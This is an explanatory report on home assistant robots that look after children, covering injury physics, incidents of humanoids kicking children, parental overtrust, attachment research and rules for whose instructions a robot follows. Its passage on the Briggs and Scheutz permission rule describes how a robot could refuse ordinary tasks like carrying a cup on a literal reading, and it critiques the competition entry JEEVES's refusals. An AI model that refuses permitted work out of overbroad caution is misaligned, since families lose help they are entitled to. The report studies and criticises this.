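# Home assistant robots that look after children: conflicting instructions, missing children and proof of safety

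## What is a home assistant robot, and what is it asked to do around children?

A home assistant robot is a mobile robot, with or without arms, that does household tasks such as carrying a cup, picking toys off the floor or telling a child that it is time for bed. It takes instructions, which are requests or orders that people give by voice, through a phone app or by remote control. In a family, several people will give it instructions, including children, who may not recognize a danger that an adult would avoid.

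These robots are still rare. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put shipments of humanoid robots for all uses, not only homes, at about 2,500 in 2024 and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. They describe the more versatile robots as "glitchy" and calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

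### Types of robot

The simplest type is the wheeled companion, which has a screen and cameras on a wheeled base. It drives around one floor of the house, talks and takes pictures, but cannot pick anything up. *Designing Robots for Families* (Xu, Michaelis and colleagues, 2026) placed one such robot, Temi, with eight families. A mobile arm has one or two robot arms on a wheeled base, so it can lift a toy from the floor, but it cannot climb stairs. A humanoid has a head, arms and usually two legs. Companies favour that shape because people built doors, stairs and kitchens to fit human bodies. Robots with legs have to balance, so they are liable to fall if they lose power, whereas wheeled robots stay standing.

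### From instruction to movement

When someone says "put the toys in the basket", a robot with the traditional design handles the request in stages, each with its own program. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. Perception finds and labels what the cameras see, such as the toy, basket, rug and child. The robot also keeps a record of its surroundings, usually a map of the floor with named places and the last known positions of objects and people. Task planning breaks the request into steps (go to the rug, grasp the nearest toy, go to the basket, let go). Motion control then works out the wheel speeds or joint angles for each step and corrects them many times a second. An error in one stage affects the later ones, so if perception misses the child on the rug, the planned route won't take her into account.

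Xu and colleagues' Temi ran on a modest version of this scheme. In their example, a family wants the robot to suggest that two children do their homework apart if they are sitting together. In the early evening, a scheduling program sends the robot to the dining table, a place the researchers have saved on its map, and the robot takes a photograph. The controller waits until a small object detector on a local computer finds two people in the photograph, then sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text). The model confirms that two children are doing homework, and the robot makes its suggestion.

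A vision-language-action model replaces most of this chain with one trained system that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from a Californian maker of humanoids, lays out how one works. Engineers used to give a humanoid separate controllers for walking and for handling objects, plus a program to switch between them: walk, stop, steady, reach, grasp, walk again. Helix 02 instead has three layers that run together:

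- The slowest layer interprets the scene and the instruction and sets a goal, such as carrying the bowls to the counter.
- A faster layer turns that goal, along with readings from the cameras, fingertips and joints, into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second.
- A balance layer carries out those targets 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it in simulation on over 1,000 hours of human motion data, and it took the place of 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

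In Figure's demonstration the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, through 61 actions, with nobody stepping in.

Merging the stages makes it harder to put safety checks between them. A programmer can read Temi's intermediate results ("two people at the table") and add a check between any two stages. Figure's slow layer passes on what the company calls latents, strings of numbers that nobody can read as a plan. With such a model, it is easier to check the instruction going in or the movements coming out.

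A robot may also use different models for talking and moving. The product page for 1X's humanoid robot, *NEO*, lists a built-in large language model for conversation and another model, Redwood, for chores. A robot could therefore give sensible advice about hot pans and still handle a hot pan badly.

### Teleoperation

When the robot cannot do a task alone, a person elsewhere can see through its cameras and control it. This is called teleoperation, and 1X sells it as Expert Mode. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on NEO, the expert is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and sees through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye height. The owner schedules the session and gives the expert access by voice or phone. The light rings in place of NEO's ears are a different colour while the expert is connected. 1X promises to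 blur people in the video, and owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter. 1X also gets data from each session to train its AI model. Owners can control NEO themselves from anywhere, with the app and a headset.

Remote control means that a child's safety may depend on the judgement of someone outside the home during the session. It also lets a parent at work move the robot's arms. A robot under human control can still be slow and clumsy. SMARTmania describes an early press trial in which a person controlled NEO throughout. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, needed two minutes to fold one garment and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

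### What is on sale or in trials in late 2026

NEO is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg (66 lb). Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. 1X takes a refundable $200 deposit and lists US deliveries as starting in 2026; deliveries elsewhere will start in 2027 at the earliest. The company lists a carrying capacity of 25 kg, more than most four-year-olds weigh. It promises early owners only "basic autonomy", and SMARTmania reports that 1X blocks all cooking at the start. A product-liability lawyer writing on Mondaq says NEO does 60–70% of its work by itself and a human operator does the rest. The lawyer cites no measurement, and 1X's product page has no such figure, so it is best to treat it as a rough guess.

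Figure 03 is about twice as heavy. CzechCrunch's *Rozjel už čtyři miliardové firmy* lists it at 61 kg and 172 cm, with a load limit of 20 kg. Figure began early trials in homes in late 2025, according to Mondaq, but consumers cannot yet buy the robot. In September 2026 the company published results for a newer model, Helix 2.5, from tests in 30 homes that were not in the training data. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes the three chores: collecting scattered objects, including toys, into a basket; folding towels and putting them away; and making beds. The robot finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise comparable model that was not pretrained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour.

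That is a large gain, and it addresses a problem that Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), an announcement by a company that builds models for robots, had presented as central to the field: every home has different objects in different places. But the numbers are Figure's own and have not been independently peer reviewed. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), also wrote that the company had rented the 30 homes, so probably no family was living in them at the time. Tests in an empty living room would not show that a robot can pick up toys with a child on the floor beside it.

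The Chinese company Unitree began shipping its R1 humanoid around the end of 2025 at $4,900, about a quarter of NEO's price, according to Mondaq. Fauna Robotics, a New York start-up, makes Sprout, which Fox News describes as about 3.5 feet (107 cm) tall and roughly 50 lb (23 kg), with simple grippers for hands. Fauna sells Sprout as a platform on which developers build and test applications, so how much it does unaided will depend largely on what they build.

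In a February review of the field, *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) judged that laundry folding and tidying were the chores closest to real use in homes. Cooking was furthest off. Robots had shown single skills, such as grilling meat, but none had attempted a complete recipe for pasta or salad. The review covers chores and does not assess looking after people.

### Four jobs around a child

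"Keeping an eye on the children" can mean several different jobs, and their demands differ a good deal.

A robot may simply be doing a chore, such as folding towels, while a child plays nearby and an adult is looking after her. The robot has to avoid harming the child itself, which means noticing her and keeping its arms and anything it is carrying clear of her.

A home assistant robot may play with a child or teach her. The child is then the user, and what the robot says matters as much as how it moves, because she may act on what she hears.

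The robot may be asked to watch a child and report trouble. To do this, it must identify the child, find her again when she leaves the room, recognise trouble and alert an adult who can still help.

A home assistant robot may also be in sole charge of children, with no adult close enough to act. It then has to deal with whatever happens, including choking, a stranger at the door or a child who refuses to do as it says.

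Looking after children requires a robot to act faster than chores do. Rivière and Denain note that robots typically work 3 to 10 times slower than people, and argue that a robot doing chores while its owner is out could be five times slower and lose none of its value. That holds for laundry, but a robot that slow might not reach a toddler before she gets to the stairs.

1X, Figure and Fauna do not describe their robots as suitable for sole charge of a child. 1X presents NEO as light, soft and free of places where fingers could get pinched. Figure says Figure 03 has foam at its pinch points and soft textiles in place of hard machined parts. These claims are about being near people in general, and neither 1X's feature list nor Figure's announcement mentions children. The next section considers whether soft materials are enough to prevent injury to a child. NEO also tells jokes and stories and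 plays games, but 1X does not say for what age. Fauna comes closest to addressing children, since it names schools among the places it built Sprout for. 1X's app lets an owner monitor NEO and communicate remotely, which a parent could use to look in on a child, though 1X does not advertise it for that.

The lack of a claim that a robot can look after children will not stop owners from leaving it in charge of them. A parent who goes to the shop and leaves a child at home while the robot folds towels has put the robot in sole charge without changing any settings.

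### What families have let a robot do

In a field study, Xu and colleagues visited ten families near an American university, each with at least one child aged 7 to 14, and asked them to choose from a set of 20 cards around five routines to hand over to a robot. Seven families chose limits on screen time and other fun activities, six chose the morning routine, five chose brushing teeth before bed, and five chose a regular bedtime. For each reminder, parents and children agreed with the researchers when and where the robot should act, whom it should address and what cue should prompt it. One boy's morning list included taking his medicine as well as getting dressed.

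Eight of the families then had the robot for about four days. It could drive to saved places, take a photograph, look for a family member and speak. It gave 77 reminders, 49 of them after its camera had detected the right situation and 28 when somebody checked its screen. The number of reminders per home ranged from two to 25.

Parents liked having the robot do the nagging, and those in five families felt that their children took reminders better from it. But the robot could not make anyone comply. One boy, told it was time for bed, answered "shut up, robot". Another spent most of his time on his iPad upstairs, where the robot could not go, possibly to escape its screen-time reminders. A third child said the robot was not going to hit him, "unless it tells my parents". Xu and colleagues suggest that reminders could work better if parents were involved, which in effect would mean the robot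 reporting to them. They also note that this could shift the roles of parent and robot and raises questions about privacy within the family.

The robot also made mistakes that would be more serious if it were watching a child. It mistook a daughter for her mother and gave her the mother's reminder. It warned a boy about screen time while he was reading a book with a friend. In four homes it failed to dock with its charger, and the battery ran down without anyone noticing. A dead battery matters little when the robot's job is to remind someone to tidy up, but it would leave a four-year-old unwatched while a parent believed the robot was watching.

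Five of the eight households also broke from their usual schedule in those few days. One family's daughter fell ill, and another family moved dinner to the patio, where the robot could not follow.

As some of the parents pointed out, four days is too short to tell whether the robot was useful or just new. The families were mostly white and better off than average, and the researchers acknowledge that children's own views are underrepresented. These families had the robot speak during routines that the parents still enforced. The study did not test whether the robot could keep a child safe.

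### An example household

An example household makes the questions in the following sections easier to follow. A four-year-old and a ten-year-old live with a parent, a grandparent and a humanoid robot about the size of NEO. The robot can talk, carry things, open doors and send messages to the parent's phone. The kitchen door leads to a garden. On a day in the school holidays, the parent is at work, the grandparent is at home with both children, and the robot is tidying up. Before leaving, the parent told the robot to keep the four-year-old indoors. This is a standing instruction, meant to hold until withdrawn. The parent named no exceptions, and the grandparent was in another room when the parent gave the instruction.

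## How can a home robot harm a child in its care?

A home assistant robot can injure a child directly, for instance by falling on her. It can also fail to protect her from a hazard such as an open garden gate, or lead the adults to watch her less closely. Some researchers also fear that a child who spends much of her early life with a robot will lack the human company she needs to develop.

### Impact and falls

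A typical four-year-old is about a metre tall and weighs about 16 kg. If a humanoid of NEO's height carries a tray at elbow height, the edge is level with her face but with an adult's waist. Her head is large for her body, her neck is weak and her skull is thinner than an adult's.

A young child is harder for a robot to avoid than an adult. An adult who sees a robot coming usually steps aside, but a young child may run at it, sit down behind it, grab its hand or try to climb it. A 16 kg child hanging from the arm of a 30 kg robot adds more than half the robot's weight on one side, which could pull it over on top of her.

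How badly a collision hurts depends partly on the robot's kinetic energy, E = ½mv², where m is its mass in kilograms and v its speed in metres per second. A robot that falls over also releases energy, equal to its mass times gravitational acceleration (9.8 m/s²) times the distance its centre of mass drops, which is roughly 0.8 m for a humanoid of this height. The table compares the two humanoids from the previous section.

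| | NEO (30 kg) | Figure 03 (61 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow walk, 1 m/s | 15 J | 30.5 J |
| Normal adult walk, 1.4 m/s | 29 J | 60 J |
| Falling over | about 235 J | about 480 J |

Fifteen joules is about the energy of a 1.5 kg bag of flour dropped from a metre. Figure 03, the heavier robot, carries twice as much at the same speed. How much reaches the child depends on where she is standing. If she is free to move and the robot pushes her along, her body and the robot's padding absorb only about 5 J in an impact with NEO and 6 J with Figure 03. If her back is against a wall, they may have to absorb all 15 or 30 J.

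A robot falling over is a bigger danger than a slow collision. Either robot releases about 16 times as much energy when it topples as it carries when moving at 1 m/s. The floor would absorb much of that energy, but a toddler underneath could take a large share.

A robot that falls may go on to hurt people as it tries to get up. Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, describes a Unitree G1 humanoid that lost its balance in front of an audience and bloodied a man's face with its limbs. A social media user quoted in the article blames the robot's attempt to get up, saying that its training rewards any movement that puts it back on its feet. That is one user's explanation, but NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* describes a similar case, in which a robot at a school sports day tripped, fell and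 then kicked at the performers around it.

Soft materials reduce some of this danger. The average force of an impact is the energy divided by the distance over which the contact gives way. Stopping NEO's 15 J within 1 cm takes an average of 1,500 newtons, compared with 500 with 3 cm of foam. If NEO fell and one spot took the whole impact, the same foam would still leave an average of nearly 8,000 newtons. Padding also doesn't reduce the robot's weight if it ends up lying on a child.

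### The kick in Urumqi

Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a fast-moving limb can do more harm than a whole robot moving slowly. In an invented but plausible case, a 3 kg lower leg swinging at 5 m/s carries 37.5 J, more than the entire Figure 03 robot at a slow walk.

The best-known injury of this kind happened on 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, at an amusement park in the Urumqi botanical garden in Xinjiang. A humanoid robot in a clown wig was performing martial arts for a crowd of children. Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) describes a video in which the robot moved forward across a carpet, punching and kicking, then turned and kicked a boy of about six in the abdomen. He bent double and could not stand up. His parent later said he was all right, but complained that the staff had not reacted.

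AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as "likely" a G1 and notes that nobody has established exactly why it kicked the boy. Liberty Times' *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), which draws on Chinese press reports, says the person in charge of the park was controlling the robot at the time. Notizie.it's *Cina, robot colpisce un bambino con un calcio nello stomaco* treats remote control as an online claim without official confirmation. An operator may have mistimed a command, a stored routine may have run with a child in the way, or the controller may have malfunctioned. There is better evidence that the park had put up no cordon and that nobody was keeping the children back.

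In an earlier case, on 12 November 2025, a robot stepped forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face while she was visiting a science museum in Xiangyang with her kindergarten. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. A museum official said that the person at the remote control misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*. Yangcheng Evening News' *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) reports that the robot was in a test rehearsal for a show that had not yet opened, and that the family has since settled.

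A cordon does not always protect children from a robot. In March 2026, a robot dancing inside a cordon in Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face with its outstretched arm. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* reports that handlers pulled the robot away and it carried on with its programmed routine. Robots on wheels can hurt children too. The AI Incident Database also lists a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall in 2016.

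These press reports are relevant to homes, even though a robot doing housework has no reason to do a flying kick. NDTV reports that the G1 weighs about 35 kg, close to NEO's weight, so even a light humanoid can hurt a child. A remote operator who misjudges distance in a museum could make the same mistake in a kitchen, with a narrower view and more furniture in the way. The reports cannot show how often robots injure children, because nobody has counted the shows without injuries.

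The precautions are also harder to copy at home. In China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026), a manager at another Chinese amusement park, quoted under a false name, says his park assigns an operator and a safety officer to every show, clears the crowd before any large movement, and doesn't allow the robot to make large, fast movements while it is interacting with children. He adds that the industry has no common standard and each venue polices itself. A family has no safety officer and cannot clear children from the living room each time the robot bends down.

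### Trapping, hot drinks and knives

A robot's arm can stop moving and still press on whatever is in front of it. Ta Nea gives the torque of the G1's joints as over 100 newton-metres. At the end of a 40 cm limb, 100 newton-metres produces a force of 250 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25 kg sack. A child could get her fingers caught in an elbow joint, or get stuck between the robot and a cupboard. Closing the gaps between moving parts protects her fingers, but to avoid pinning her against furniture, the robot has to sense that it is pressing on something and let go. Ta Nea also reports that a former Figure engineer alleged in a lawsuit that the company's robots were powerful enough to break a human skull, but the newspaper gives no measurement to support this.

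The things a home robot carries can be more dangerous to a child than the robot itself. Hot tea spilled from a metre up lands on the head and shoulders of a four-year-old, whose skin burns faster than an adult's. 1X initially blocks its NEO robot from cooking, which removes some of the hottest loads, but clearing a table or emptying a dishwasher can still involve hot drinks, glasses and sharp knives.

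A robot can also make a home more dangerous without touching the child. It may leave a knife near the edge of the worktop, push a chair under a window while it tidies, or leave the garden door open. Parents arrange their homes around what a child can reach, and a robot that rearranges the furniture can undo that work. Engineers use formal hazard analysis to search for such cases before an accident. The section on showing that a robot is safe enough covers this method.

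### Missed dangers and late responses

When a robot is looking after a child, missing a danger can be as serious as making a bad movement. If it is only folding towels, an adult can catch what it misses.

The robot may also have very little time. In the example household, suppose the four-year-old is four metres from the kitchen door and walks at 1 m/s. The robot has four seconds to notice her, work out that she is leaving and either speak to her or reach the door. The parent is at work and cannot stop her, even if the robot sends a message. The grandparent might stop her if they were carrying a phone and the robot messaged it, but the parent set up the robot to message only the parent's own phone.

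Some dangers are also easy to miss. A child who is choking may make no sound, and one who has swallowed a tablet may go on playing.

In 2010 the journal *Interaction Studies* published a debate on robot nannies, opened by Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield. Two of the commentators, Castellano and Peters, said a parent would need the robot to know where the children are, what they are doing, how they feel and what they are likely to do next, and to relate all this to events around them. *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010) reports that the two thought robotics was far from this. AI models have improved greatly since then, and a later section examines how well they now recognise danger in a home. The requirement still seems right, because a robot that detects a child and a chair must also work out whether the child is about to climb.

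### Adults who watch less

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a watching parent catches 95% of dangers and a robot catches 80%. If both watch and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1% (0.05 × 0.20). The robot alone misses 20%. If a parent who used to watch all the time now watches half the time, the household misses about 10%, twice the 5% it missed before the robot arrived. On these figures, the family is better off only if the parent still watches at least 79% of the time. That threshold is higher if the robot and the parent tend to miss the same things, such as a child behind the sofa. But if the parent was already cooking in another room and not watching, the robot can only help, as long as it does not lead her to stay there longer.

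Much depends on how adults respond to the robot. *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics* (Borenstein, Howard and Wagner, 2017) uses "overtrust" for two mistakes. A person may accept a risk because she believes the robot can do something it cannot, or she may accept too much risk because she expects the robot to reduce it. A parent makes the first mistake if she leaves a toddler in the bath with a robot that cannot recognise drowning. She makes the second if she lets the child climb higher than usual because the robot is standing underneath.

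Borenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which a mobile robot led people to a meeting room. For some, it first took a wrong turn into a different room. During a staged emergency afterwards, people followed the robot out even when it had guided them badly. Participants often said they thought it knew more than they did or could not fail. In earlier tests in a virtual building, most people who had seen the robot make a mistake chose not to follow it, so simulations are a poor guide to how people behave in a real building.

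These adults were in an emergency and had little time to think. Parents know their own homes and children far better and see the robot's failures every day, but that familiarity may not help much. In the family study by Xu and colleagues, the robot's battery ran down unnoticed in four homes.

There is very little direct evidence on whether parents supervise their children less after a robot arrives. No studies seem to have measured this, or whether the children have more or fewer injuries. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, the essay that opened the 2010 debate, Sharkey and Sharkey collected online customer reviews of a talking Hello Kitty robot that could not move around. One parent wrote that an older daughter no longer had to babysit her brother, and another wrote that the robot watched her son in the bath. Sharkey and Sharkey could not authenticate the reviews and did not offer them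 as rigorous evidence, and some may well be jokes.

If parents come to rely on robots for childcare, they will probably do so gradually. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who took part in the debate, predicted that manufacturers would avoid advertising childcare because it would expose them to legal claims. They would sell appealing robots, perhaps with a disclaimer, and leave parents to discover that a robot can keep a child busy. Another commentator, Whitby, described parents who at first limit the time a child spends alone with the robot, then relax the limit as their working hours grow. In their reply, Sharkey and Sharkey agreed that this was more likely than false advertising. In 2026, companies are selling humanoids for chores and conversation, which also fits this pattern.

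### Attachment and deception

The Sharkeys would object to robot nannies even if engineers could prevent every accident, because a robot that reliably keeps a child safe and amused allows her parents to stay away for longer. The argument concerns children who are in a robot's care all or nearly all of the time, especially babies and children up to five.

Two studies provide evidence that children treat robots as companions. Sharkey and Sharkey cite an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, who gave preschoolers Sony's robot dog, AIBO, and a stuffed dog. The children said similar things about both toys, but they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. In another study, toddlers aged 10 to 24 months shared their day-care centre with a small humanoid robot for five months. They bonded with it more than with a teddy bear and came to treat it as a peer.

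The Sharkeys also conclude that a young child left with a robot would at best form an insecure attachment to it and would more probably develop an attachment disorder. In developmental psychology, attachment is the deep emotional bond between an infant and her main carer. Secure attachment depends on the carer's sensitivity, the ability to notice an infant's signals, understand them and respond promptly in a suitable way. A robot could respond every time a child cried and still respond badly, because a child who has lost a toy needs a different response from an abused child.

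For this last step they rely on extreme cases. They cite research on children in Romanian orphanages, whose intellectual development fell far behind that of children raised in their own families, and Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys, who clung to a cloth-covered dummy for comfort but grew up with abnormal behaviour. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the orphanages deprived children of much more than a sensitive carer, and a robot can respond to a child in ways that a cloth dummy can't. The monkeys developed more normally when the dummy swung from the ceiling, so even a little responsiveness may matter. These studies show that infants suffer badly without proper care, but we can't infer from them what happens to a child who has both a robot and attentive parents.

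Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that they have no direct experimental support for their view, and point out that it would be unethical to get it by leaving children with robots for long periods. They do not claim that occasional use does harm, and they suggest that for a securely attached child it may be no worse than a few hours of television.

They also object to deception only in some cases, and see nothing wrong with the illusion a puppet show creates. They argue that an illusion becomes harmful when it draws a child into a false relationship or leads her parents to overestimate what the robot can do. Overestimating the robot could put the child in physical danger, because a robot that chats well and remembers her name may seem better at noticing that she is choking than it is.

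Bryson thinks significant psychological damage is unlikely. She expects people to use robots much as they use television, with parents still responsible for how long a child spends with a robot. She thinks a robot's steadiness may comfort some children, but she worries that some will prefer a predictable machine to people and carry that preference into adult life.

The Sharkeys told their critics that they had chosen the extreme case on purpose. Engineers often test a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the failure began, and the Sharkeys wanted to do the same with childcare. They noted that all the commentators, with the possible exception of Belpaeme and Morse, thought exclusive care by a robot was a bad idea. Bryson and the Sharkeys therefore disagree less than they first appear to, since she is mostly describing ordinary family use and they are mostly describing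 a child who has little other care. It is still unclear how many hours with a robot, and at what age, begin to do harm.

The commentators gave different answers. Movellan thought that children over 12 months would come to no harm, because they would already have formed their main attachments. Ruiz-del-Solar set the threshold at five and suggested that a robot could keep older children company when they would otherwise be home alone. Zoll and Spielhagen argued that even short periods with a robot could be worse than television, because a robot, unlike a television, encourages a child to form a relationship with it. None of them had data on children regularly cared for by a robot.

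### What later family studies can show

Research since 2010 has mostly looked at robots that join in while a parent is present. For *It's Not a Replacement*, Ho, Hubbard and Mutlu (2024) visited ten families, each with a child aged three to five. Mother and child read storybooks at a table with Misty II, a small robot that offered prompts and responses about the story. Asked afterwards how they would want to use such a robot, the mothers said they wanted a collaborator that would add to what they already did with their children. Ho and colleagues call this parent-robot collaboration.

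This is some evidence against the idea that parents are eager to hand over their children. But the visits were short, and the ten volunteers were all mothers, eight of whom had at least a bachelor's degree. They had just read with their child while researchers were in the house. What they say they want may differ from what they would do on a bad evening with a deadline, when Whitby expected good intentions to fail.

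Ho and colleagues also review studies in which robots seemed to help. In one, a robot for toddlers aged one to three prompted more three-way interaction with a parent than a tablet did, though the session lasted only eight minutes. In another, families with children aged three to seven read with a robot for three to six weeks, and the researchers concluded that the robot could improve some aspects of how parent and child interact. Both studies used robots designed to involve a parent, so they provide little evidence about robots that look after children without a parent present.

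Even less is known about babies. In UNSW's *Bringing up baby* (2024), the robotics researcher Eduardo Benítez Sandoval writes that only a few studies of babies and robots exist and that the effects on early development are largely unknown. He also argues that a robot cannot take over the parents' role. In the 2010 debate, Melson raised the milder possibility that robots reduce the time children spend with other people, even when nobody uses one as a nanny. Researchers could study this by measuring that time in ordinary homes, without putting any child in a robot's sole care.

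### Restraining a child

A robot that can recognise danger could also act on it. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine one that takes matches from a child, stands between her and a fire, or holds her back. They admit that it would be hard to object if a robot stopped a child from running into traffic. But they worry about relying on the robot to decide what counts as dangerous, and give the example of a robot that takes away a child's doughnuts to prevent obesity.

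The robot can also physically injure the child. In the example household, it has an instruction to keep the four-year-old indoors. If she heads for the kitchen door, it can tell her to stop, stand in the doorway or take hold of her arm. Telling her to stop is physically the safest option but the easiest to ignore, and the children in the study by Xu and colleagues ignored some of their robot's reminders. Standing in the doorway may work, but she may try to squeeze past the robot or climb over it. Holding her arm is the most likely to keep her inside but also the most likely to hurt her, because she will pull and twist and the robot may fall. If she is running from a fire in the kitchen, she could die because the robot held her back.

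## Whose instruction should the robot follow, and when should it refuse?

The two simplest rules both fail in a family. If the robot always obeys its owner, the parent in the example household can keep the garden door shut from an office across town, while the grandparent, who can see smoke in the kitchen, cannot get the robot to open it. If the robot obeys whoever spoke last, the four-year-old can cancel her parent's instruction by saying "open the door".

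### Who has authority over what

The robot needs a record of each person's authority, meaning their right to have the robot follow their instructions on a given subject. Authority depends partly on the subject. For example, a child may tell the robot which game to play but not to unlock a door. The table shows one way the example family might set this up.

| Instruction | Parent | Grandparent | Ten-year-old | Four-year-old |
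|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop moving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Play a game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bring scissors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlock the garden door | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bring medicine | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change these permissions | Yes | No | No | No |

Everyone can stop the robot, because a needless stop usually does little harm and the four-year-old may have her fingers caught in its elbow. The rule in the last row of the table protects all the others. Briggs and Scheutz built a similar division into a robot's software at Tufts University (*Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, 2015). A supervisor can give the robot ordinary goals, but only an administrator can give it goals from a reserved list.

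What each person knows also matters. Someone in the house is a better source on what is happening there, but isn't better informed about everything. The parent at work has the right to decide whether the four-year-old goes outside, but cannot see the smoke. The grandparent can see it, but may not know why the parent wanted her indoors, perhaps because the pond cover is broken.

### Five conditions for accepting an instruction

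Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions that an instruction must meet before a robot accepts it. Scheutz's essay in The Conversation gives a good test case, in which a preschooler orders a robot to throw a ball out of the window.

- Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it? A robot that has only learned to put toys in a basket cannot throw, so it would refuse. That refusal has nothing to do with safety, and it would disappear with a software update that taught the robot to throw.
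- Capacity: is the robot physically able to do it? It needs a free hand and a ball within reach.
- Goal priority and timing: can it do it right now? If it is carrying a glass, the ball has to wait.
- Social role and obligation: does the robot's role oblige it to do this for her? The table lets her choose a game. Whether this is a game depends on how somebody worded the category.
- Normative permissibility: would it break a norm, meaning a rule about what the robot must, may or must not do? The answer depends on what is under the window.

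Scheutz writes that the ball might land harmlessly in a yard, or in a busy street, where a driver could swerve and crash. He also imagines a child who pretends to play catch and then ducks, so that the ball flies out of an open window behind her. Catch is an allowed game, so the robot would have to notice the window and guess what she was planning.

In the software, the last two conditions meet in a single rule:

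obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

When a person wants something done, the robot adopts the task as a goal if its role obliges it to do the task and it has no permission to leave the task undone. It has that permission if the task could harm anyone, including the robot, and the rule then gives it no reason to adopt the goal.

This causes trouble around small children, because "possibly" sets no threshold for how likely the harm must be. Almost anything a robot does near a toddler could possibly hurt her, so on a literal reading the robot could refuse to carry a cup across the room. The rule also covers only harm to people and robots, so it would let the robot send a ball through a neighbour's greenhouse if nobody was inside. The robot also has to know which actions cause harm. Briggs and Scheutz hand-wrote a rule for one such action, walking off an edge.

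Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated that rule with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A person tells Nao to walk forward, but its sonar detects no support ahead, so it refuses, giving that as the reason. The person repeats the order and Nao objects that it is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it and gives the order again, and Nao walks forward. The promise works as an exception to the safety rule, and Briggs and Scheutz describe no check on whether the person will keep it. That hardly matters in a laboratory, but in the example household, the ten-year-old could get the garden door open by promising to hold the four-year-old's hand. A family therefore has to decide who can grant exceptions as well as who can give orders. Briggs and Scheutz call their demonstrations proofs of concept and list tests with ordinary users as future work.

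### The roboethics competitions

In 2021 the organisers of a competition at RO-MAN, a conference on how robots and people interact, set teams a similar problem in a household with more members. Robohub's *RO-MAN 2021 Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes a single mother who is a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The robot had to fetch objects, and Roboethics to Design & Development's *Challenge Details* lists what it might find in the simulated house, including alcohol, bleach, a kitchen knife, an adult dose of Tylenol, and the mother's wallet and gun or taser. Each request specified a requester, an object and a recipient. The organisers' sample program applied the "obey the owner" rule strictly, fetching objects for the mother and answering everyone else with "No way I am doing this for you".

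Seven teams tried, but only one sent in a full submission, according to Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021). Its robot, JEEVES, acts as an extension of the mother and does only what she would accept. It follows five rules:

- Only an object's owner can have it delivered to someone.
- The robot rejects any delivery that would create a hazard.
- It delivers no alcohol while the mother is out.
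- The recipient must know how to handle the object.
- The robot rejects a delivery if the object could harm someone near the requester.

The team published JEEVES's answers to three requests. The boyfriend asks for an alcoholic drink, and JEEVES refuses unless the mother makes the request herself. The mother asks for sensitive work documents while the others are at home, and JEEVES will hand them only to her. The daughter asks it to give chocolate to the baby, and JEEVES refuses because the dog is in the room and chocolate is bad for dogs. The last answer is odd because it doesn't mention whether a baby should have chocolate, and shutting the dog in the kitchen would have dealt with the stated danger.

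The judges found the design clear and simple to implement. But Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) reports that throughout their discussion they worried it was too narrow to apply to other situations. For instance, JEEVES depends on sorting objects into harmless, hazardous and personal ones, but an object's danger can change with the situation. Tae Wan Kim, a professor of business ethics, asked whether the robot should give the daughter her mother's gun if an armed thief broke in. That example is debatable, because handing a frightened teenager a gun could easily make things worse. A better one is a piece of jewellery that the mother buys for her daughter's birthday, which is harmless to a teenager but could be dangerous to the baby or the dog. A member of the design team added that some things will stop being hazardous to the baby as it grows up.

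Judges also disliked the reliance on one person. Timothy Lee, who works in mechatronics, asked what would happen if the mother was drunk and made the wrong decision, and others asked about a second parent who disagreed with her. In an online poll of 172 people, about 60% disliked JEEVES's assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good, although about 43% thought it dealt effectively with the ethical problems.

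Open Roboethics Institute's *Second Roboethics Competition* (2022) summarises the five entries to the second competition, held at the robotics conference ICRA in 2022. One entry, EthioFetch, checks that both the person requesting an object and the person receiving it are allowed to have it. In the example household, this would stop the ten-year-old, who is allowed scissors, from having the robot take them to the four-year-old, who is not.

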